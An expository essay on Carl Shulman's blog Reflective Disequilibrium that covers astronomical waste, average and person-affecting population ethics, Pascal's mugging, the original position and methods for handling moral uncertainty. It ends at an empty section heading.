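# Carl Shulman's Reflective Disequilibrium on moral uncertainty, population ethics and Pascalian reasoning

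## What is Reflective Disequilibrium, and what problem do its philosophical posts address?

*Reflective Disequilibrium* is a personal blog that the researcher Carl Shulman started in March 2012. Most of its posts are research notes on charity, migration, farmed animals and the long-run future. A few are philosophical, and most of these concern whether the number of people who might live in the future should by itself determine what we do now. The title plays on "reflective equilibrium", philosophers' term for the state in which a person's general principles and judgements about particular cases agree.

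Shulman has a philosophy degree from Harvard and attended law school at New York University. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Carl Shulman* (2021), Shulman has worked at a law firm, a hedge fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which studies risks from advanced AI) and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By the time of the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose arguments the blog often discusses, directed the institute. Shulman and Bostrom have written several papers together, on subjects from embryo selection to the moral status of digital minds, so Shulman writes about Bostrom's ideas as a collaborator.

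Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists fifty posts on the blog, seventeen of them from 2014 and none from 2017. They range from about 300 words to about 5,000. A typical one takes a narrow factual question, such as how brain mass divides between humans and the main farmed land animals, and works through the available figures. Shulman apparently also keeps hundreds of unpublished drafts, so the public record is partial. Seven of the fifty are mainly philosophical:

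- *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, 24 March 2012
- *Utilitarianism, contractualism, and self-sacrifice*, 8 May 2012
- *Philosophers vs economists on discounting*, 9 May 2012
- *Rawls' original position, potential people, and Pascal's Mugging*, 16 July 2012
- *Future Filter Fatalism*, 22 December 2012
- *Population ethics and inaccessible populations*, 21 August 2014
- *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations...*, 30 November 2019

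Rice's timeline runs to mid-2022, but its last entries from *Reflective Disequilibrium* are two pieces on biological risks that Shulman published on 15 October 2020. Ghost, a publishing platform, also has an undated directory entry for a publication called *reflective disequilibrium*, with Shulman as its contributor, so the blog may have moved there.

### From starlight to lives

In a post on nuclear winter, Shulman quotes a passage from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilised history so far may be only a tiny fraction of the total.

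Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The clearest case is an event that kills everyone. Shulman asked Luke Oman, a co-author of a 2007 modelling study of nuclear winter, how likely a nuclear war would be to do this. For the study's scenario of 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, Oman guessed that the chance of nobody surviving was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned from the Toba volcanic eruption of some 70,000 years ago.

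One can weigh a chance like that by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With seven billion people alive, Oman's range implies between 70,000 and 700,000 expected deaths from extinction. The same war could starve billions. If only the deaths of living people count, extinction is a small part of the expected harm from nuclear war. It becomes the largest part only if the people who would have lived later also count, and then the expected harm depends heavily on how many of them there might be.

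*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and nobody uses the output of the other stars at all. If the local supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, holds about 10^13 stars, an advanced technology could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each, and a human mind needs about 10^17 operations per second, then each star could support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38 at any one time. If each mind lives for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives. Those people would be running as software, so a reader who doubts that software can be conscious will want a lower figure. Bostrom's estimate for biological humans is 10^23 at a time, which is fifteen orders of magnitude smaller,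 but the argument still holds.

Bostrom concludes that safety should come before speed, even though delay also loses lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might speed up or slow down settlement by only years or decades. Delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is one per cent of a billion and the future may well be longer than a billion years.

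The same arithmetic applies to far smaller reductions in extinction risk. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion, and survival leads to a settled supercluster only one time in a million. Multiplying 10^38 lives by both fractions gives 10^14 expected lives for a single century of that future. That is more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today, so the project would outweigh anything one could do for the living alone.

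Two of Shulman's posts from September 2012 support the factual side of this. In one, Shulman estimates that existing methods, spread across the world and pushed to their limits, could raise global research effort more than a hundredfold, so starfaring seems to depend less on a lucky invention. The other addresses the worry that civilisations devoted purely to expansion ("Locusts") would outpace those that spend resources on good lives ("Eudaimonians"). Shulman answers that Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed, then turn to producing welfare once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

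*Future Filter Fatalism* is less encouraging. The Great Filter is whatever stops civilisations from spreading to the stars. If most of it lies ahead of us, then nearly every civilisation like ours has failed, whatever it tried. Our adopting a safeguard is then strong evidence that it will not work, unless we have good reason to think we are highly unusual in adopting it. This does not change the value of survival, but it makes it harder to believe that we can really reduce the risk.

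### What the conclusion rests on

Bostrom's sums rely on the total view, which holds that a population is better the greater its total welfare. People commonly draw on such sums to support longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that it is the dominant priority. 80,000 Hours says the 2021 interview with Shulman covers "a few reasons Carl isn't excited by 'strong longtermism'".

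In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the value lost through delay, but writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as Shulman did in the blog's first substantial post. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste* suggests keeping "waste" for delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the value that depends on whether humanity survives.

The argument from a large universe to an overriding duty depends on three premises. The first is that the value of lives adds up without limit, so that the last trillion happy people contribute as much as the first trillion. If value levels off as population grows, 10^38 lives might be worth little more than 10^11. The second is that possible people count. Almost everyone in Bostrom's future will exist only if we act in certain ways, and a moral theory can deny that failing to create such a person is any loss. The third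 is that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance must get weight exactly proportional to its probability, with no threshold below which it is reasonable to ignore it.

Bostrom also relies on two less obvious assumptions, which Shulman examined in the blog's first weeks. One is that welfare does not lose value merely by coming later. Economists often discount future benefits by about 3% a year. At that rate, a benefit loses half its value about every 23 years and is worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one after 230, so welfare billions of years away would count for almost nothing in Bostrom's argument. Shulman tests the idea by imagining a sealed spacecraft full of hibernating rabbits that will never interact with our world again. Most people think it matters little whether the rabbits wake after 5 years or 50. Constant discounting also makes a benefit in a million years over a thousand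 times as valuable as the same benefit 230 years after that, which seems absurd. This is a good argument against a fixed rate of pure time preference. It does not apply to discounting for the returns that money could earn in the meantime, and Shulman warns that economists "are not fools" for keeping the practice.

The other assumption is that the future would hold more good than bad. Shulman imagines computing hardware optimised for pleasure ("hedonium") and for pain ("dolorium"), and asks which would yield more per unit of energy. By default, Shulman expects them to be equal. Animals may well feel pain more intensely than pleasure, because a fatal injury reduces their expected offspring by more than one mating increases it, but this need not hold for minds that are designed rather than evolved. If the two are equally efficient, a moderate excess of hedonium over dolorium makes the total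 positive, and even weak benevolence among our descendants might be enough to produce that excess. Equal efficiency is only a starting guess, though, and it doesn't determine how much of each anyone would make. Shulman also accepts that someone who gives pain extra moral weight will trade the two off at a different rate.

Even if all this is right, people may not be obliged to make sacrifices for a better outcome. Peter Singer argues that since we should ruin a good suit to save a child drowning in a pond, we should give up comparable sums for children dying far away, and others extend the reasoning to future generations. Shulman objects that the pond case is a poor test of self-sacrifice, because a well-paid rescuer who loses a $1,000 suit can probably expect to benefit overall, in purely selfish terms. So our readiness to save the child is weak evidence of how much we owe people from whom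 we can expect nothing.

### Pascal's mugging

Someone can exploit the rule about small probabilities, even though it looks like plain arithmetic. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the 3 to the 3, and so on) 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

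The stranger is almost certainly lying. Let p be the chance that paying saves the victims, V the number of victims, and c the value of five dollars in the same units. Paying has the higher expected value whenever p × V is greater than c, so for any fixed p the stranger only has to name a V larger than c/p. This strategy would fail if p shrank fast enough as V grew to keep p × V small. Yudkowsky points out that p does not shrink that fast on a standard way of formalising Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, so V can grow much faster than p shrinks.

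Pascal's original wager offered an infinite reward for belief in God. A familiar reply is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, so the infinities cancel. A finite threat is harder to cancel. One reader of the post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would dictate, and that with numbers this large, even a slight difference stops the two possibilities from cancelling. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated this way and had no instinct to dismiss the mugger. His post offers no solution, and he says only that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the money.

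Two years later, Bostrom (2009) retold the story in a three-page paper, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet. Philosophers are still working on the problem. Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, which they say leaves classical decision theory intact.

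Like the mugger's, Bostrom's earlier argument multiplies a small probability by a vast number of lives. If we refuse the mugger because chances that small deserve no weight, we may also have to dismiss a one-in-a-billion-billion cut in extinction risk. Bostrom's case is less bad, however, because the mugger can name any number, whereas Bostrom's is fixed by a count of stars. Multiplying 10^38 lives by a probability of 10^-50 would give a negligible result. The probability of extinction is also not always minute. Oman's lowest guess is 1 in 100,000, and people insure against risks of that size. But the difference that one donor or project makes can be minute, and in those cases the comparison with the mugger has some force.

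The posts on the three main premises include one on inaccessible populations (2014), which examines additivity, and one on person-affecting views (2019), which examines whether possible people count. The Rawls post (2012) gives possible people a say and then considers what a negligible chance of existing would be worth to them, so it also bears on small probabilities. In the 2021 interview, Shulman sets aside the size of the future and argues from what governments already spend to save living citizens.

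## Do average and person-affecting views make the far future unimportant?

Bostrom's sums assume that a happy life adds the same value however many others there are. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls the central part of this assumption Period Independence. It divides history into long periods, such as centuries, and holds that how well history goes as a whole depends on how well each period goes, and that what one period contributes does not depend on what happens in the others. One century can still cause the next to go better or worse, but a good century adds the same value whether the millennium before it went well or badly. A trillion centuries like ours would therefore be worth about a trillion times as much as ours.

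Beckstead supports this with a story called "Our Surprising History". World leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, to build a system for deflecting asteroids. Scientists then discover that people from an inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that these people were very numerous and had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the asteroid system matters much less than they thought because the universe has already contained so much value, which seems a strange reason not to protect Earth.

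Two kinds of theory do give the leaders' argument some support, though. The average view ranks populations by welfare per person, counted here over everyone who ever lives. If a great many excellent lives have already been lived, adding more barely changes the average. On the diminishing-value view, each added life contributes less as the population grows, so the large ancient population reduces the value we can add. Both theories look like good ways to resist Bostrom's argument, since population can grow by many more orders of magnitude than quality of life can.

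In the 2014 post on inaccessible populations, Shulman leaves the leaders' reasoning unchallenged and asks what our history actually contains. Beckstead had already said in a forum discussion that the case for the far future could probably hold even if value had an upper limit, and that Shulman was going to publish a post with similar points.

### Averages in a crowded history

Suppose an inaccessible population has p members with average welfare a, and we add n lives at welfare a + w. Total welfare is then pa + n(a + w). Dividing by n + p gives a + wn/(n + p), so the new lives raise the average by wn/(n + p). The table shows this increase for two sizes of inaccessible population.

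| New lives (n) | Gain if p = 100 billion | Gain if p = 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.091w | 0.0000001w |
| 1,000 billion | 0.909w | 0.00001w |
| 10^17 | just under w | 0.5w |

If p is 100 billion, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, 1 trillion new lives raise the average only ten times as much as a single generation of 10 billion would at the same level of welfare. No future, however large, can raise the average by more than w, which is eleven times the gain from that one generation. This is a good reason to avoid extinction, but hardly an astronomical one. If p is 10^17, 1 trillion new lives raise the average almost exactly a hundred times as much as 10 billion do, and a future of 10^17 people raises it five million times as much as one generation does.

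So a lot depends on who belongs in p. Shulman distrusts the best-known count of past humans, the Population Reference Bureau's 108 billion, because it starts from two people in 50,000 BC as a play on Adam and Eve. When other hominids and great apes are included, Shulman puts the past population at one to three orders of magnitude above the present generation. For other animals, the past exceeds fifty years of business as usual by six or seven orders of magnitude, because most of their nervous tissue is in small invertebrates that have existed for hundreds of millions of years. Someone who counts only beings capable of moral agency therefore has a moderate preference for the future, while someone who counts animals reaches something close to Beckstead's conclusion. Almost all the gains in the second case could come from our own solar system.

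This does not show that the leaders were wrong. Their discovery really does make the asteroid system less important, on these theories. But it also shrinks the value of everything else they could do for anyone's welfare, and what grows is the ratio between a very large improvement and a small one. (Whether a theory on which all our options matter less should also have less influence on our decisions is a question about moral uncertainty.)

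Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general version of the argument and credit Shulman's post with sketching it. They show that as the inaccessible population grows, the average view converges to a critical-level view, which adds up the amount by which each life's welfare exceeds some threshold. The threshold here is the average welfare of the inaccessible population. This is because the gain in the formula is nearly wn/p when p is much larger than n, and wn/p is proportional to the summed excess. A common form of the diminishing-value view, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, converges in the same way, though how large p must be depends on the function.

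They also work through an example in which ten billion people are alive with welfare 1, a possible future holds 10^17 people with welfare 2, inaccessible lives average 0, and the chance of a catastrophe that prevents this future is one half. If there is no inaccessible population, the average view implies that cutting the chance by one in ten thousand is worth giving up 0.02% of the present generation's welfare. With 10^13 inaccessible lives, their low estimate for past mammals after weighting by lifespan and cortical neurons, the same cut is worth giving up 40%. With 10^20, a cut of one in twenty million would be worth giving up all of it. In the middle case, the answer depends on the size of the past and hardly at all on the size of the future, so a future of 10^52 people would justify no greater sacrifice than one of 10^17.

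This convergence is a problem for anyone who holds the average view, because much of the view's appeal is that it avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. The Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up of far more people with lives barely worth living. But Tarsney and Thomas show that if the lives we can't affect have an average welfare of about zero, as they may if most belong to small animals that die young, then on the average view adding enough barely good lives is better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones.

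One response is to average only over people we can still affect. This makes agents at different times work against each other. In a case Tarsney and Thomas describe, the earlier of two agents creates a miserable life purely to lower the average the later agent will face, so that the later agent will create three happy people rather than one slightly happier person. Both agents would have preferred the three happy people without the miserable one.

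If each additional person adds less value than the last, the importance of future generations depends on how quickly that value falls. If each person contributed half as much as the one before, future generations would hardly matter. Shulman points out that people who hold such views rarely have so steep a decline in mind, and usually treat value as close to linear when adding a million people to seven billion. If past populations are large relative to ours, adding one generation or ten is also a small proportional change, so value should be close to linear there too.

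For much bigger increases, Shulman uses the logarithm of population as an example. The supercluster's light output is about 25 orders of magnitude greater than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Multiplying the population by 10^25 adds 25 to its base-10 logarithm, while a 10% increase, about one more generation on top of all past humans, adds 0.04, so the ratio is about 600. That is large but far smaller than the ratio of the populations, and a curve with an upper limit could give a much lower figure. I'd treat the logarithm as an illustration, since diminishing value doesn't imply that particular curve.

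### Why an averagist might bet on an empty universe

Civilisations elsewhere could make p larger still. If many are as populous as ours might become, Earth's descendants will always be a tiny share of the total, and the average view is close to linear over any population we could produce. But nobody knows whether these civilisations exist. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and our acts could change the average enormously if the universe is otherwise empty, but barely at all if it is full. The empty universe therefore dominates the calculation, and an averagist should act as if the distant populations did not exist, even when they probably do.

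Tarsney's *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* takes this to its limit. Ava, an average utilitarian, thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that nobody else is real, and that otherwise there are 10^18 welfare subjects. Ava can take one unit of welfare or give a thousand units each to a thousand others. The gift raises the expected average by about 10^-12. Taking the unit raises it by about 10^-9, almost entirely because Ava might be alone, so Ava should be selfish.

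Shulman falls back on Earth's past, which is not in doubt the way aliens are, but it is uncertain whose lives count. Suppose we give a 10% chance to the view that only humans do, so that p is 100 billion, and otherwise use 10^17, keeping w the same. The expected gain from one more generation of 10 billion is then about 0.009w, while a future far larger than either past population gains about w. The ratio between these gains falls from ten million to 110. So the case for an overwhelmingly important future on the average view seems to need near certainty that animals belong in the average, which few people have.

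*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* offers a reply based on the self-indication assumption, which it uses to give worlds with more observers a higher probability. If a world's probability rises in proportion to its population while our influence on its average falls in the same proportion, the two effects cancel. Shulman considers a different reply, based on decision theories on which we should choose as though we were setting the choices of everyone who reasons as we do. If civilisations everywhere neglect their futures because each is a tiny part of the universe, they might together reduce the universe's value by 10%. This reply would not help much if technological civilisations are very rare compared with simpler life that has welfare but makes no such decisions.

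One commenter on the 2014 post objected that no philosopher advocates the average view, and another recalled John Broome cutting off a dinner conversation on the grounds that nobody takes it seriously. That is slightly too strong, since Tarsney and Thomas list Hardin, Harsanyi and Pressman as defenders, and economists use averages constantly. In *Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) proposes a newer, related view that takes the average welfare of the people born at each time and adds up the averages, so that ancient Egyptians have no bearing on whether a child born today makes things better. On this view, the length of the future matters greatly, but its size at any one time does not. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, object that the value of a life still depends on irrelevant other people. Adding averages can also favor an outcome that is worse for everyone.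 Two people with welfare 10 each score 10 if they are born in the same generation, but two people with welfare 9 each score 18 if they are born in separate generations.

The commenter who dismissed the average view also argued that, while many disputes in population ethics trade the average against the total, a long, prosperous future improves both, so it should also be better on theories that lie between the two. Critical-level views can be an exception. Twice as many people at 20% of the critical level are better on average and in total than the original number at 10%, but worse on a critical-level view, because every one of them falls below the line. The exception disappears if future lives are above the critical level. Another objection was that ordinary charity also improves both the average and the total, so existential risk work has to be compared with it. The reply in the comments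 was that a long, prosperous future improves them far more. This repeats Shulman's argument, which needs a large p to work for the average.

### People who will exist whatever we do

Someone can accept this arithmetic but deny that it matters, because nearly everyone in the far future is a merely possible person. The philosopher Michael Plant argues along these lines from a symmetric person-affecting view, on which only necessary people, those who will exist whatever we choose, count. The welfare of contingent people does not count, whether it is good or bad. Which sperm meets which egg depends on tiny differences in timing. Almost anything we do slightly disturbs traffic, conversations and weather, and these disturbances spread until all the children born are different from those who would otherwise have been born. Future generations are therefore contingent on nearly every choice. Plant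 concludes that we should concentrate on short-run benefits to long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens or ants.

In the 2019 post, Shulman disputes the number of necessary people, or the amount of welfare they could have, rather than the moral theory. Bostrom had made part of this case in "Astronomical Waste". On a person-affecting view, if nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, each of us would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of living that long below 1%, given how badly people forecast technology, and those who did might gain billions of subjective years with greatly expanded capacities. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, 250,000 times as much as 40.

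The choice of view changes how much delay we should accept for safety. On the total view, Bostrom would accept a delay of 10 million years to lower extinction risk by one percentage point. On a person-affecting view, the far future still matters, but people now alive must survive to benefit from it. A little under 1% of them die each year, so a year's delay is roughly as bad as an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

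The argument from life extension also requires that one person's welfare can keep growing. Bostrom concedes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but hopes that new technology would convert resources into well-being more effectively. If a life can contain no more good than a thousand ordinary years, a 1% chance of it is worth ten years, which is less than the 40 years we would lose anyway. One may also doubt whether a being with a vastly altered mind a billion years from now would still be you.

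Shulman's second possibility is that we could benefit aliens. No influence of ours travels faster than light, so every alien born before our influence arrives is "necessary", meaning that it will exist whatever we do. Once stray radiation from Earth reaches the aliens, it changes which of them are born later, so the number of necessary aliens can only fall. Our help must reach them while they are still alive. A signal sent 500 years from now would always be 500 years behind the first radiation. A ship would fall further behind as it travelled. At 99.9% of the speed of light, its lag would grow by about a thousand years over a million light years. The argument therefore depends on aliens existing and on at least some of them living for centuries or far longer. It also depends on our descendants doing them good, and on this view the descendants themselves matter only as a means. Shulman accepts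 that the stakes would be lower than on other theories, since the existence of most of the aliens we affected would depend on what we do.

### Does a copy count as an extra person?

The remaining possibility is fission. Imagine that surgeons transplant the two halves of your brain into two empty heads, and that each recipient remembers your life and has your character. Something similar might happen more easily if people could scan a brain and run it as software. If both successors count as necessary people because they are continuous with you, copying could expand the necessary population without limit. The usual arguments for longtermism would then apply, provided that future minds descend from people alive now.

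Philosophers disagree about what happens to you in such a case. Some say that fission kills you, because you survive only if exactly one future person continues your mind. Lefty and Righty would then both be new people, and Shulman agrees that this would change little for person-affecting views. He links the more favourable answer to the multiple-occupancy view, on which two people shared your body all along. But Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* points out that on the orthodox version of this view, Righty does not exist if nobody performs the operation, so Righty would still be contingent. One can revise the view so that both exist either way, but then splitting a person with welfare -100 into two with welfare -99 counts as an improvement for both, though it nearly doubles the total suffering.

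Thornley argues that person-affecting views have a problem whichever answer they give. Anna can live an unsplit life with welfare 80, or have welfare 70 before splitting into two branches, Lefty and Righty, with welfare 100 each. If Lefty and Righty are both extra people, views that forbid harming existing people for the sake of new ones imply that we should not split Anna. Yet Anna would surely gain from having Lefty alone as a successor, and it is hard to see how adding Righty could turn that gain into a loss. Counting each branch at half weight fails in a similar way. So a view that is truly about what is good for people should count both branches in full, but it can then require us to turn happy people into crowds of successors with lives barely worth living, or to give up nearly everything good in our lives for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a long future full of successors.

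These conclusions closely resemble the ones that drive people away from the total view, so I think the argument is strong against anyone who adopts a person-affecting view mainly to avoid such conclusions. It is weaker against someone who thinks it matters that the successors are continuous with us, since a sacrifice for my own future is not much like a sacrifice for strangers. Thornley finds this difference little comfort, but admits to having no further argument about the sacrifice case.

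Tomi Francis has a separate objection that doesn't involve brain surgery. A hundred people exist, and we can add ten billion more. In outcome A, nobody is added and the hundred have welfare 40. In B, the ten billion are added and everyone has 41. In C, they are added and have 100, while the original hundred have 40. B seems better than A, since the hundred gain and the newcomers have good lives. C seems better than B, since ten billion people gain enormously while a hundred lose very little. It follows that C is better than A, even though C differs from A only by adding ten billion happy people.

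Defenders can answer by choosing in two steps. They first discard any option that is clearly worse than another containing the same people, which removes B, and then choose what is best for the necessary people. The hundred fare equally well in A and C, so either is permissible. *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests discarding options in the first step when a whole set of theories agrees that they are worse. With a two-step rule, B can be the right choice when C is unavailable but the wrong one when C is available. That seems tolerable in a rule for choosing but odd in an account of which outcome is better. Some defenders accept this and give up the search for a single correct ranking. They see helping existing people as one reasonable aim among several, and think we owe possible people only minimal consideration, such as not creating them to suffer.

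Even that minimum undermines Plant's conclusion. If a miserable contingent life counts as bad, and one in a million of 10^38 future lives would be miserable, there are 10^32 lives that we have reason to prevent or improve. Only the symmetric view avoids this, by ignoring all future misery except that of necessary people, and many philosophers reject it for that reason. The two-step rule does not avoid the argument about life extension. Its second step is to choose what is best for people who will exist anyway, and if some of them might live for a billion years, that choice depends on the far future.

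## How much should vast stakes count when the odds are tiny or the moral theory is in doubt?

Even if possible people count and their welfare adds up without limit, Bostrom's argument still requires giving tiny probabilities their full weight. Shulman approached this issue in July 2012 through John Rawls's "original position", an imagined choice in which people agree on the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls held that they would first choose equal basic rights, then a rule allowing inequalities only if removing them would make the worst-off even worse off. In May 2012, Shulman had complained that this makes the parties "infinitely risk-averse for no clear reason". A party who had an equal chance of being anyone and maximised expected welfare would choose the society with the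 highest average welfare.

The parties in Rawls's original position know that they exist. If they didn't know this, each would have a better chance of existing in a larger population. A world of a trillion people offers a thousand times as many chances to exist as a world of a billion, which seems to give the parties a reason to accept the total view and even the Repugnant Conclusion. Shulman argued in a July 2012 post that this reason is weak, because there are so many possible people that even a society that endorsed the Repugnant Conclusion would give each of them only a negligible chance of existing. The parties would therefore care about features of society other than its population size.

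A rough calculation shows how negligible. If people could differ at only a thousand places in the genome, with two variants at each, there would be 2^1000 genetically distinct possible people, or about 10^301. Now compare a society of 10^10 people with welfare 100 each and one of 10^13 people with welfare 1 each. A party's chance of existing is 10^-291 in the first and 10^-288 in the second. If never existing counts as zero, expected welfare is 10^-289 in the first and 10^-288 in the second. The larger society is ten times better, and it would be ten times better for any number of possible people, because that number divides both sides. So a party who maximises expected welfare ends up with the total view, however small the chances are. (The zero is open to dispute. Nebel, in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, uses risky choices on behalf of people who might not exist to argue for the Repugnant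 Conclusion, and finds difficulties for leading views about how a life compares with nonexistence.)

The smallness of these chances does matter if the parties also care about something that doesn't depend on their existing, such as whether the people who do exist are free. Let c be the value a party places on that freedom and V the value of the party's own life. Giving up the freedom to get the larger population is worthwhile only if V is more than about 10^288 times c, and no ordinary life is worth that much. But if V has no limit, someone could win the party over by promising a good enough life, which is Pascal's mugging again. Ignoring such small chances would not fully solve the problem for a purely self-interested party, who would then have no reason to care about any feature of a society in which they will almost certainly never live.

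### What a rescuer can expect in return

How much the parties know also matters in Shulman's May 2012 post on self-sacrifice. Shulman expects the rescuer at the pond to end up better off, despite the ruined suit, because parents in a rich country would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars to save their child's life, and the child may earn millions. If the family returns even 1% of a million-dollar benefit, the rescuer receives $10,000, and the story of heroism also helps the rescuer's reputation.

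The philosopher Richard Chappell points out that morality can demand far more than a suit. It forbids you to steal the cure for a deadly disease from a chemist who is about to mass-produce it, even if you will otherwise die. Shulman replies that nearly everyone benefits from this rule in advance, as with fire insurance, since each of us is much more likely to be one of the millions who need the cure than the one person able to steal it. His reply is less convincing for another of Chappell's cases, the slave-owner who must free his slaves at the cost of his way of life, because owner and slaves would both agree to that rule only if they didn't know which of them they would be.

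Strangers in poor countries and future people are outside most such bargains. Shulman compares registering as a bone marrow donor, which had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a life, with giving to malaria charities, which save many times more lives per dollar. An American might still sensibly favour the registry, because a general practice of registering is worth at least hundreds of dollars to each American. By the same reasoning, a temporary collapse of civilisation is almost as bad as extinction, because both kill the people in the bargain, so the vast difference Parfit saw between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone largely disappears.

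None of this refutes a duty to make large sacrifices, and Shulman remains sympathetic to utilitarianism in many areas. *More Drowning Children*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tests whether distance explains our reactions by imagining a surgeon who is operating by remote control on a patient in China when a student in the room there starts to choke. The example is a good argument against the distance explanation, but it does not test Shulman's, because the student could repay the surgeon. A better test would be a rescue that nobody could ever trace to the rescuer. Most people would probably still think it right to help, though they might feel less obliged.

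### When the theories disagree about the stakes

A person who can't decide between the total view and its rivals still has to act. Bostrom (2009) notes in *Moral uncertainty* that we can't simply put our credences into expected utility theory, because many moral theories deny that we should always maximise expected utility. In his 2014 post on inaccessible populations, Shulman mentions several ways to proceed, which can give different answers to the same question.

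Suppose a fund can back Safety, which cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or Relief, which saves 1,000 people alive today. It can also back a mixed programme that achieves nine-tenths of each project's benefit. There are 10 billion people now, and there will be 10^38 more if humanity survives. On the total view, Safety is worth 10^29 lives. On a view that counts only people alive now, Safety is worth 10 lives and Relief is worth 1,000. The fund's manager has 40% credence in the total view and 60% in the other.

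An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its values on each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory. This requires a common scale. One such scale counts a life saved today equally on both theories. Another sets each theory's worst possible outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Here the range from worst to best is 10^38 lives on the total view and 10 billion on the other view.

In the parliamentary model, which Bostrom developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it, and one does what the parliament would decide. This avoids adding the values up. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* favours proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without a deal, Safety would have a 40% chance of winning and Relief 60%, so Safety's supporters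 would expect to get roughly 40% of what they want and Relief's roughly 60%. Both groups do better than that by agreeing on the mixed programme.

| Method | Safety | Relief | Mixed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, in lives | 4 × 10^28 | 1,000 | 3.6 × 10^28 | Safety |
| Expected choiceworthiness, by range | 1 × 10^-9 | 60 × 10^-9 | 55 × 10^-9 | Relief |
| Parliament with binding deals | 40% of votes | 60% of votes | all votes after a deal | Mixed |

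Under each of the first two methods, the verdict hardly depends on the credences. If we count in lives, Safety beats Relief unless credence in the total view is below about one in 10^26. If we count by range, Relief beats Safety unless that credence is above 99%. This supports the warning in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019) that we can't argue straightforwardly from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, partly because there are several reasonable ways to compare theories.

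Shulman calls the strength of a theory's preferences in such a comparison its "loudness", and shows that the range method gives odd results. If two theories agree about everything except that one assigns enormous value to riding an invisible pink unicorn, that theory's best outcome is a unicorn ride. All the real options then differ by only a tiny fraction of its range, and the theory loses almost all its influence. The average view would lose influence in the same way in a crowded universe, because its range includes emptier universes in which we could change the average a great deal.

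*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) calls the moral parliament so underspecified that it is largely unclear how it would behave, and develops a version based on bargaining theory. If delegates have nothing to trade, majority voting can also produce a cycle. Three equally credible theories might rank the options A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. A different two-thirds of the delegates would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

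The result also depends on when the delegates bargain. Suppose they don't yet know whether history contains only Adam and Eve or 10^17 earlier lives, and think each equally likely. Controlling a decision is worth 1 to the average view's delegates in the first history and almost nothing in the second. It is worth 0.5 in both histories to the delegates of a rival theory, perhaps one about honesty. If each group controls half the decisions in each history, both expect 0.25. If the average view controls nine-tenths of the decisions in the first history and none in the second, its delegates expect 0.45 and their rivals 0.275, so both groups would accept this division.

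We live in the crowded history, so under this bargain the average view would have no influence. That weakens the 2014 post's main argument, because the average view may no longer have much influence in the cases where it implies that the far future is important. But nobody made this bargain, and delegates who already know about the 10^17 earlier lives would lose by keeping to it. Shulman describes both possibilities without choosing between them.

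### The Evidentialist's Wager

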